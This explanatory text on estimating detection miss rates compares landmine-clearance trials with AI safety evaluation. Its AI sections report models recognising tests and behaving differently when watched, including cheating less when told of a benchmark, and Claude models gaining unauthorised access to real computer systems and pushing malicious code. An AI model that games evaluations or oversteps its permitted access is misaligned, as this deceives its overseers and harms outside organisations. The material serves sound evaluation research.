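Testers could try to keep the trial from affecting how deminers work by hiding disarmed mines in ground the deminers believe is a real minefield. Gaal considers this hardly achievable, for three reasons.

- **Sample size.** Most mines would have to be shallow, as in real minefields, where deminers rarely miss them. To show a miss rate below 1%, the testers would need at least 299 mines. If they spaced them as widely as the explosives at the Cambodian site described earlier, the test would cover about 49 hectares.
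- **Secrecy.** Deminers often know where the local minefields are and talk to the people who live nearby. They would also notice unusual monitoring.
- **Safety afterwards.** Once deminers learned about the test, they could never be sure whether the next minefield was real, and might take less care in one that was.

The third objection is the most serious, because neither more money nor better planning would remove it. An authority could announce that it sometimes plants disarmed mines, so that nobody feels deceived, but this would protect deminers only if they kept treating every mine as live.

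These objections support Gaal's view, described earlier, that no trial can measure how many mines deminers miss in practice. It is unclear whether a trial gives too high or too low a figure, because danger makes deminers more careful in the field but boredom may make them less so. The lanes in the 2005 trial held about one target per square metre, more than 1,600 times the density of explosives at the Cambodian site. A deminer who expects to find targets often may search differently from one who has found only nails for a month.

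A trial that isn't blind can still justify rejecting a detector. If the detector gives no signal above a mine whose position the operator already knows, extra care in the field will not make it work.

Gaal's objections apply differently to AI. A company can mix thousands of planted dangerous requests into the traffic reaching its request filter, and a missed one need not hurt anyone if the company intercepts the answer. Secrecy is harder to maintain because the language model behind such a filter may recognise a planted request.

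### How often AI models recognise a test

Test awareness matters most for language models, which can read a test's instructions and have often learned about evaluations from their training data. Measured rates of test awareness depend heavily on the method.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one came from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the group of tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

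The model mentioned tests much less often in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests designed to reveal scheming, it wrote in 27% of cases that someone was testing its alignment, although the separate copy recognised nearly all of these transcripts as tests. So a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it believes the situation is real.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When AISI asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so a developer who tracked only those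 mentions would have thought that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that six models with public parameters all represent tests and real use differently in at least some of their layers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

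### What recognition does to the results

A model's recognition of a test matters for certification only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing test awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding test awareness reduced it. It also discusses a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more.

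In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative. On that task, telling Fable 5.2 about the benchmark would have led testers to understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

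Other tests make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to every miss rate.

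Developers do not always publish the information needed to judge the effect of test awareness. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little information about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

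A system's ability to recognise tests can greatly raise the upper confidence bound on its miss rate. Suppose a request filter built on a language model blocks all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, but could recognise 990 of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other ten show how it behaves in use. The upper bound is then 26%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 count. This calculation is pessimistic, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while filtering requests.

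### Models that mistook real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

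This resembles the danger in Gaal's third objection, that people who have been in a realistic test may later treat a real minefield as another test. But the instructions do not fully explain the models' behaviour. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one older model continued its attack after suspecting that the target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as poor operational security.

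The search for other incidents was a detection task with an unknown miss rate. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts left out a set that contained the fourth incident. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but finding four out of four supports a POD of only 47%, so the scan could have missed others.

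AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or test awareness. Repeating a test that the models can recognise would not settle the disagreement.

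Evaluators should confirm that an environment is isolated before they tell a model so. They should also not assume that test awareness always makes a model more careful. A model may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt.

### Private tests, realistic cases and replayed conversations

Keeping a test private stops its answers from leaking, but does not stop a model from recognising it as a test. Williams and colleagues included two private OpenAI tests in their comparison, and GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% of the transcripts from one and 99.5% from the other as tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes also removing information about specific tests and monitoring methods from the training data. Even without that information, a model could still notice that a question looks like part of a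 test. Cam acknowledges that the case for removal rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

Evaluators can make test cases more realistic by including the untidy files, vague instructions and interruptions of ordinary work. Ivanov, who designed a set of such tests, reports making them indistinguishable from real use. That result depends on who tries to tell them apart, and a later model may detect clues that an earlier one missed. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a poor substitute because, as Hobbhahn warns, it may only hide the model's awareness of being tested.

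Williams and colleagues avoided invented cases by replaying real conversations. They removed users' identities from past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. The method also predicted behaviour after release better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

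Replay can still be badly wrong about a particular failure. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system.

Replay is also a poor way to measure rare misses. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier example, then 1.3 million replayed requests (about the number of conversations Williams and colleagues analysed) would include about 13 dangerous ones. Even if the filter blocked all 13, the result would support a POD of only 79%.

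Models that use outside tools are harder to replay, because evaluators cannot let an untested model send real emails or delete real files. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original code and past tool responses, among other aids. A model comparing real and simulated runs then chose the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Outside evaluators also rarely have access to a company's private conversations. When the researchers used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

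An evaluator can at least measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it is told about the test, by running the same cases with no mention of testing, with a statement that they are a test, and with different descriptions of the test's purpose. If the miss rates differ, the certificate should use the highest. Matching rates would still leave some doubt, because the model may have recognised the cases as tests in every version.

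## Estimating rare misses from how nearly the system failed

Counting hits and misses gives the same upper bound on the miss rate for two detectors that each find 59 mines out of 59, even if one of them gave only a faint signal for half the mines. If testers also measure how close each detection came to failing, they can learn something about misses that are too rare to appear in a trial.

### The margin of detection

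Gasser and Thomas call this distance from failure the margin of detection. In their example, two metal detectors find every target in a trial, but measurements from their circuits show that one was at the limit of its ability, while the other could have found the targets in much harder conditions. With the weaker detector, a slightly deeper mine or a tired deminer could cause a miss.

One way to express the margin is to compare the power of the target's signal with the power of the background noise, in decibels (dB):

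margin in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / background power)

A signal ten times as powerful as the background has a margin of 10 dB, and one a hundred times as powerful has 20 dB. Gasser and Thomas imagine a standard detector that gives 45 dB for an easy target and 5 dB for a difficult one, and a new detector that gives 40 dB and 6 dB. The new detector is weaker on the easy target, but both have more than enough margin there. Its signal from the difficult target is about 26% stronger relative to the background, which makes it the better detector for small mines.

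Testers can measure the ground's effect in the same way. If a standard target gives 5 dB in standard conditions and 3 dB at a particular site, the detector loses 2 dB at that site. According to Gasser and Thomas, the signal from a small piece of metal in air falls with the fourth power of its distance, so moving the metal from 100 to 110 millimetres away weakens the signal by 32%. If signal power follows that rule, a loss of 2 dB shortens the detector's range by about 11%.

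### Scrap metal as extra evidence

Gasser and Thomas propose treating the scrap metal fragments that deminers dig up as test targets, because scrap is much more common than mines. The deminer records how deep a fragment lay, then drops it into a plastic container of known depth and places the detector on top to measure how easily the detector picks it up in air.

Suppose a deminer finds a nail 10 centimetres down. In air, the detector picks up the nail from 12 centimetres away and a certain type of mine from 15. The mine gives the stronger signal, so the deminer would probably have detected the mine at that depth in the same soil. Hundreds of such finds would test the detector, the soil and the operator together, on ground the deminers know is dangerous.

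This evidence is limited to the fragments that deminers found. If a careless operator skips a strip of ground, the fragments there never enter the records, and the recorded margins still look adequate. A supervisor could detect such gaps by hiding a few fragments at known positions. Gasser and Thomas presented their method as a proposal and called for research to turn it into a simple rule for deminers.

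### Maximum detection height

Testers can also measure the margin without special equipment by finding the maximum detection height, which is the greatest distance between the detector's search head and a target at which the detector still gives a clear signal. The operator knows where the target is, so the result depends mainly on the instrument and its set-up, not on how well the operator searches.

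During the 2005 trial in Croatia that Gaal analysed, four operators measured each of four detectors twice, using PMA-2 mines buried 3 to 11 centimetres deep in the difficult Obrovac soil. The results varied enough that someone comparing a single measurement of each detector could easily have picked the wrong detector.

If the heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean M and standard deviation s, the probability of detection at depth h is

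POD(h) = Φ((M − h) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in a spreadsheet as NORM.S.DIST. The detector finds half the mines at depth M, and 95% of them at M − 1.645 × s. The standard deviations in this table follow from the analysis of variance that Gaal published.

| Detector | Mean maximum height (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Estimated depth for a POD of 95% (cm) | Same depth with 95% confidence (cm) |
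|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 7.4 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| X | 8.0 | 0.76 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Y | 10.0 | 0.74 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Z | 9.4 | 1.46 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

The last column allows for the uncertainty of estimating a mean and a standard deviation from only eight measurements. It replaces 1.645 with 3.19, the factor for a sample of that size. The calculation supports a POD of 95% for detector X down to 5.6 centimetres, whereas counting hits would require finding all 59 of 59 mines at that depth. Eight measurements can replace those 59 mines only if the bell curve is right. The calculation also treats the measurements as independent, although each operator made two of them.

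These depths are also optimistic because, in a blind search, the head may not pass directly over the mine and the operator may hesitate over a faint signal. Gaal compared the measurements with the blind trial in the same soil. For all four detectors, the depth at which operators found half the mines was less than the mean maximum detection height. Gaal therefore treats maximum detection height as a measure of the best performance a detector could achieve in a blind trial.

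The recording rule also favoured the detectors. If an operator detected the mines at 8 and 10 centimetres but not the one at 9, the testers recorded 10. When Gaal reanalysed the data, counting each mine as a separate hit or miss, the estimated heights fell by 0.2 to 0.4 centimetres.

### Why the longer reach can be worse

Gaal warns that a detector with a slightly greater average reach may miss more shallow mines if its reach varies more. For example, at a depth of 8 centimetres, detector Z finds about 83% of the mines and detector X only 50%. But 5 centimetres is about four standard deviations shallower than X's average reach and only three shallower than Z's, so at that depth X misses about 0.004% of the mines and Z about 0.13%, over 30 times as many. X misses fewer mines than Z at depths shallower than about 6.5 centimetres. Most mines lie near the surface, so X could be the better choice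 even though its average reach is 1.4 centimetres shorter.

Eight measurements cannot establish a miss rate as low as 0.004%, so that figure should not go on a certificate. X's true standard deviation could be as large as 1.5 centimetres, in which case the detector would miss 2.6% of mines at 5 centimetres. Even the difference in variability between X and Z could be due to chance. The example is still a good reason to measure variation as well as average reach.

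### POD curves

A POD curve shows how the probability of detection changes with depth. Testers can fit one to the hits and misses of a blind trial, which include the operator's search errors. Gaal uses the logistic model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × depth

Here p is the probability of detection, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a hit. The coefficient β₁ is negative because deeper mines are harder to find. A computer finds the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed hits and misses most likely.

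Suppose the fit gives β₀ = 12 and β₁ = −1.5 per centimetre. At 8 centimetres the right-hand side is zero, so the detector finds half the mines. At 6 centimetres it is 3, which gives a POD of 95.3%. At 2 centimetres it is 9, and the estimated miss rate is 0.012%, or one mine in about 8,100.

That last figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. A normal curve with the same depths for 50% and 95% detection would give a miss rate of about one in 4 million at 2 centimetres, a 500-fold difference. An ordinary trial could not show which curve is right, because the two nearly coincide at the depths where misses are common enough to count.

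The choice of depths also affects how well a POD curve can be estimated. In the May 2003 trial, no type of mine covered a wide range of depths, so a POD curve would have had very wide confidence limits. In 2005, with mines at only three depths, the logistic model did not suit all the data. Gaal recommends burying one or two mines at each 1-centimetre step, down to a depth where the detector finds fewer than half.

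Both curves also fall almost to zero misses near the surface, but a distracted operator can miss a mine at any depth. If that happens with one mine in 200, the true miss rate at 2 centimetres is at least 0.5%, about 40 times the logistic estimate. This is another reason to include shallow targets.

### A radar that seemed to find extra mines

Yvinec gives an example, based on a real case, of a curve that misrepresents valid data. The device combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. The operator switches on the radar only after the metal detector signals, so the radar can reject false alarms but can never find a mine that the metal detector missed. The testers bury ten targets at each depth.

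| Depth (cm) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the metal detector | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Confirmed by the radar | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The radar confirmed every find except one, at 5 centimetres. Yvinec then fits an S-shaped curve to each row. Beyond 15 centimetres, the radar's curve lies above the metal detector's, as if the radar had found mines that the metal detector never reported. This happens because the missing confirmation at 5 centimetres makes the radar's curve fall more gradually, which leaves it higher beyond 15 centimetres.

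Confidence intervals would have prevented the mistake. Two hits out of ten are compatible with a POD anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the gap between the curves is not evidence of a real difference. A better model would also include what the testers know about the device. They could fit a curve to the metal detector's results and multiply it by the radar's confirmation rate, which was 30 out of 31, so that the combined curve could never rise above the metal detector's.

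### The mine with no metal

Better curve-fitting cannot solve the problem in Gasser and Thomas's crate, where 996 mines have steel discs and four do not. If testers measure a strong signal from each of 59 mines with discs, any smooth curve through those margins will predict almost no misses, but the crate's true miss rate is 0.4%. The four mines without discs lack the property that the margin measures, so they do not lie further along the same curve.

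A random sample from the crate will probably include none of them, so testers are more likely to learn of the danger from a dog or from records of how the army laid its mines. A margin is evidence only about targets that produce the same kind of signal.

### Forecasting the worst request

AI evaluators can measure margins too. Suppose two request filters block every message that scores above 0.5, and both block all 300 dangerous requests in a test. One filter's lowest score is 0.93 and the other's is 0.52. The second filter nearly let a dangerous request through, which counting blocked requests would not show.

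A language model that answers requests may have no such score, but its answers vary, so a request it refuses once may succeed on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the chance of success, called the elicitation probability, as a margin. A request that would succeed once in a thousand attempts came closer to causing harm than one that would succeed once in a billion, even if the model refused both during the test.

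Their method estimates how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request. For most experiments, the researchers chose a fixed harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model would write it.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and select the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, represents roughly one request in 1,000.
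4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains why such a line fits the upper end of many distributions. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 32,000 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 2,400.

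The researchers generated requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all set sizes. Other experiments extrapolated over up to three orders of magnitude.

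This accuracy is useful for deciding which risks to investigate, but the forecast is not a 95% confidence bound, because it was too low in 34% of cases. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so they did not test what happens when people change their requests after release.

### When the worst kind of request is missing

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real chatbot messages labeled for toxicity. The margin was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050.

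The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. Chance affects which ten requests score highest, and this usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relation may also curve away from the straight line in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when the test omits a rare, high-risk kind of request, much as a demining test might omit mines with no metal. The line then describes only the ordinary kinds of request.

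One of their experiments shows how easily this can happen. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the messages were specially optimised attacks. A random test set of 44 messages has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 will almost certainly contain some.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much rarer. They warn that such training can make the margin a worse measure of safety, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, beyond the part the score covers. They checked 8,064 longer replies from one larger model. The original version leaked in 388 of them and the trained version in none. A certifier would need a similar check that the developer had not used in training.

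### Making failures more common

Importance sampling avoids much of the extrapolation by making failures happen more often, then correcting the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that is more likely to give harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If 100 of the unsafe version's 1,000 answers are harmful and each has a weight of 1/10,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000.

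The probability ratio is comparable to signal strength in a metal detector because it measures how far the original model was from giving the harmful answer. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful questions, using five models. The estimates generally agreed with the failure rates in those answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the true failure rate is one in 10,000, 10,000 answers contain only one failure on average, and the comparison left out questions whose ordinary answers contained no failures. The method's smallest estimates therefore remain largely unchecked.

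Rewording can also change the margin abruptly. The model Phi-4 had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to one question. For a reworded version with nearly the same meaning, the chance was 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. Burying a mine two centimetres deeper weakens its signal somewhat, but no comparable scale predicts the effect of changing a few words.

Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case across a set of such rewordings. They used 30% of 7,725 requests to forecast the other 70%, and the forecast agreed well with the results. Because they split the set at random, both parts probably contained versions of the same questions, which would make the forecast easier than one for requests on a new subject.

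### Approaching a failure in steps

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a model will choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) next, given random inputs of a stated kind. This problem is narrower, and researchers can check the answers more strictly. The model first gives every token a score, called a logit. The particular token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens is a margin in Gasser and Thomas's sense, and the rare event happens when this margin rises above zero.

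Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use this margin to approach the event in steps. They start with a population of the model's internal states, keep those with the highest margins, and generate new states that score at least as high. Then they repeat this at a higher level. If one state in ten passes each level, the probability of passing six levels is 1/10⁶, although no step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten.

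They tested the method on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For comparison, they had results from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, which was possible because the models were very small. Even that many inputs would contain only about four examples of the rarest events.

Importance sampling over input texts often found no examples of the rarest events and so gave an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent, usually gave estimates that were too high. The stepwise method was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens. For a safety certificate, an estimate that is somewhat too high is much less harmful than an estimate of zero.

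Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea without access to a model's internals. Instead of depth, they measure severity, which is how long or repetitive each response is. They keep the prompts that produced the worst responses and vary them to find even worse ones. They can estimate a probability with as few as 200 evaluations, but they generate the prompts from random numbers and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

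### Accelerated tests for driverless cars

Engineers can use importance sampling in a driving simulator by making dangerous situations more common than they are on the road. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out from behind a parked car in the dark. The engineers simulate 2,000 pedestrians and make half of them do this. Each dangerous case then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, and each ordinary case a weight of about 2.

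If the software misses 40 of the difficult pedestrians and none of the ordinary ones, the estimated overall miss rate is 40 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or four in a million. That estimate includes nothing for ordinary pedestrians, but testing a thousand of them without a miss supports only an upper bound of 0.3% on their miss rate, 750 times the estimate. An accelerated test therefore measures the dangers the engineers thought to include, and they need other evidence that the remaining cases are safe.

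The margin by which a system passes its tests can help engineers estimate how often it will miss. The car in the earlier example had to detect a pedestrian at least 21 metres away. If its software detects ordinary pedestrians at 60 metres, give or take 5, it has plenty to spare, but if the distances range from 22 to 100 metres, with several near 22, it has come close to failing. Engineers can check simulated distances by repeating some of the cases on a test track. They cannot use the margin to estimate how often the software will fail to recognise a pedestrian as a person at any distance.

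### When an estimate can support a certificate

The evaluator needs a margin measured on every target, at the setting that the certificate will name, and the margin must shrink steadily as conditions get harder. Depth and signal strength usually meet this requirement for metal mines in uniform soil. The wording of a dangerous request does not, as the Phi-4 example shows, although a filter's scores might meet it within one kind of request. The evaluator can check this by testing at several levels of difficulty and looking for failures among the easy cases. A few unexplained failures there rule out a smooth curve.

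The estimate must also predict failures that the evaluator did not use to fit it. The logistic curve above predicts 3.3 misses among 300 mines at 5 centimetres, and the matching normal curve predicts 1.8. Ten misses would cast serious doubt on both. Two or three would fit either curve, so the certifier should use the one that predicts more misses and avoid claims about much shallower depths, where their predictions differ by a factor of hundreds. Evaluators should record the prediction before seeing the result, as Williams and colleagues did in forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour.

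Even a successful prediction covers only the kinds of target in the test. If 300 targets chosen at random from the field include none that are undetectable to the system, undetectable targets could still make up 1% of those in the field. An extrapolated miss rate of 0.01% needs separate evidence that the field contains no undetectable kinds, for example from records of the mines an army used. An evaluator who cannot supply that evidence should certify the bound calculated from the number of misses and report the extrapolated figure only as an estimate.

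## Repeating the test where the system will be used

A detector that passes every test at one site may miss targets at the next. Magnetic soil disturbs metal detectors, rain moves the traces of explosive that dogs smell, and thick vegetation keeps a search head away from the ground. Armies also laid different mines in different places. A mine can also become easier or harder to find over time, as the soil above it settles and explosive leaks from its case. Testers therefore carry out site validation, a smaller trial in the conditions where the system will be used.

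### Soil measurements and the known-target check

The 2008 companion to CEN's agreement on metal detectors describes how field teams can rate soil with a detector they may already own. The operator adjusts the detector until it just responds to a 10-millimetre steel ball 14 centimetres away, then lowers it towards bare ground. The height at which the soil alone triggers a signal is the ground reference height. For the Schiebel AN19, an older model, a height below 1 centimetre indicates neutral soil, and a height above 20 centimetres indicates a very severe effect.

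Testers with a laboratory instrument can measure the soil's magnetic susceptibility at two frequencies, 465 and 4,650 hertz. The companion adds a classification based on the difference between the readings. In units of 10⁻⁵, a difference below 5 is neutral, 5 to 15 is moderate, 15 to 25 is severe, and above 25 is very severe. These limits are only a guide, because detectors respond differently to the same soil. Salty soil rarely affects a metal detector when dry but may do so after rain.

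CEN describes a fixed-depth test for checking whether a particular detector will find a particular mine, which a deminer can't determine from the soil class. The team buries a known target at the required depth, marks the spot with something non-metallic, and checks whether the detector signals. They repeat the test wherever the slope, soil colour, texture, stones or vegetation change.

Digging the hole can affect the result, especially for ground-penetrating radar. CEN's solution is to dig a second hole, refill it without a target, and wait until the radar no longer reacts to it.

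A faster test avoids digging by holding the target in the air above the detector. The operator sweeps the detector over the ground at its normal height and raises the target until the signal stops being consistent. The equivalent detection depth is

ED = TH − 2 × SH − W

where TH is the greatest height of the target above the soil at which the detector still responds, SH is the height of the search head above the soil, and W is the thickness of the head. If the detector responds to a target 22 centimetres above the soil, and the operator sweeps a 2-centimetre-thick head 3 centimetres above the ground, the equivalent depth is 22 − 6 − 2 = 14 centimetres. This assumes that the target gives the same signal in air as in the soil, which CEN expects to be true of most soils but not all.

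Like other tests that aren't blind, both checks are better for rejecting a detector than for approving one. One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of detection (POD) is at least 5%.

### 150 submunitions in Laos

In late 2014, UXO Lao, the national clearance organisation of Laos, compared systems for detecting BLU-26 submunitions, small bombs that American aircraft scattered from cluster bombs. The national standard required deminers to find half of a BLU-26 at a depth of 25 centimetres. GICHD's *UXO Lao Detection Trial Test Report* (2015) describes a blind trial of 13 combinations of equipment and operators at a mine site in Sepon.

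The testers buried 150 inert items, nearly all of them half BLU-26s, at depths of 5 to 40 centimetres. They used three areas of about 2,500 square metres each and divided the third into 3A and 3B because its soil varied. Each area also contained thousands of metal fragments. The table gives the results for four of the systems, with two-sided 95% confidence limits.

| System | Found down to 25 cm | Found from 25 to 40 cm |
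|---|---|---|
| Aqua Survey digital system | 61 of 67 (82–97%) | 72 of 81 (80–95%) |
| Minelab F3, large head | 58 of 69 (73–92%) | 69 of 81 (76–92%) |
| Vallon VMXC1 | 58 of 69 (73–92%) | 60 of 79 (65–85%) |
| Ebinger UPEX 740M, then Vallon | 29 of 64 (33–58%) | 36 of 76 (36–59%) |

The digital system had an advantage in the scoring because the testers counted its reports as hits within 50 centimetres of a target, compared with about 22 centimetres for the hand-held detectors. At the digital system's rate of false alarms, a circle with a 50-centimetre radius would contain a report by chance about 13% of the time.

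The averages also hide differences between the areas. The Vallon team found 20 of the 21 shallower targets in Area 1 but only 18 of 26 in Area 2. The confidence limits (76–100% and 48–86%) overlap, but six of the seven systems that found at least 75% of the shallower targets overall did worse in Area 2 than in Area 1.

The soil measurements would not have predicted this. The largest difference between frequencies, 41.5, was in Area 3A and is "very severe" on CEN's scale. Yet the Vallon team found 13 of the 14 shallower targets there, and the Minelab team found every target in the part it searched. In Area 2, no sample exceeded 5.5. Gullies up to 120 centimetres deep may have made that area harder to search, but the trial cannot separate their effect from the effects of soil and scrap.

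Soil also varied within each area. Four samples from Area 1 ranged from 0.7 (neutral) to 18 (severe), so a team that buried its only check target in neutral soil would have learned little about detection in the rest of the area.

UXO Lao's team, using the UPEX, abandoned 522 square metres of Area 3A because it could not get reliable readings there. The table therefore counts only nine of that area's 14 shallower targets for this system. Leaving difficult ground unsearched is safer than searching it badly, provided someone else searches it by another method. A certificate should state how much ground the system could not search reliably. Otherwise, a detector could get a low miss rate by skipping every difficult patch.

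The trial is also a good test of the known-target check. Before searching, the Vallon and Minelab teams checked their detectors on a half BLU-26 at 25 centimetres, but they still missed 16% of the targets at that depth or shallower. The UPEX teams made a similar check in air, but UXO Lao's team found only 45% of the shallower targets, and a team from the demining charity HALO Trust, using the UPEX with a different second detector, found 66%. GICHD suspects that the UPEX's 1-by-2-metre coil spreads the small signal from a BLU-26 over too large an area. The UPEX detected nine out of ten bigger, deeper objects on a separate lane, so a check with those objects would have been falsely reassuring.

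### Rain and mine-detection dogs near Kabul

Conditions for dogs can change from season to season at the same site. McLean, Sargisson and Mansfield (2005) studied this in *Detection of Landmines by Dogs*, using a test field near Kabul with 114 mines of eight types at depths from the surface to 25 centimetres. Over a year, 39 working dogs had 539 chances to find a mine across five trials.

In October 2002, after years of drought, the dogs found 78% of the mines. They did worst in April and June 2003, after heavy rain. In late September, almost four months after the last heavy rain, they still found only 60%. Temperature and wind at the moment a dog crossed a mine made no measurable difference. A tester who recorded only the weather on the day of the trial would have missed the main cause of the lower detection rates, which was the earlier rain.

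Soil samples suggest that the dogs had different problems in April and June. In April, the soil above the mines contained little trace of explosive. By June it contained much more, but the explosive had spread across the site, so the dogs had trouble telling where it came from. In one strip in April, the dogs found all four mines but also gave 11 false alarms, mostly along drainage channels running downhill from the mines. The organisation that supplied the dogs responded by requiring deminers to clear a 4 by 4 metre square around an indication if the original 2 by 2 metre square contained nothing.

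The type of mine also mattered. The dogs had difficulty finding the Type 72, a small anti-personnel mine, at every depth. They also found fewer TC-6 anti-tank mines than other anti-tank mines, although each TC-6 contains 6 kilograms of explosive. Soil above the TC-6 held less explosive than soil above the other two types. In records from clearance of the Kabul–Kandahar road, 22 of 31 missed-mine incidents involved the TC-6. This agrees with the trial but does not give a miss rate, because the records do not include the number of TC-6 mines in the road.

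Depth alone was a poor guide to whether the dogs would find a mine. As depth increased, they found fewer PMN mines but more YM-1 mines, and depth made little difference for the Type 72. A trial with only PMNs would have given the wrong impression of how depth affects detection of the other two types.

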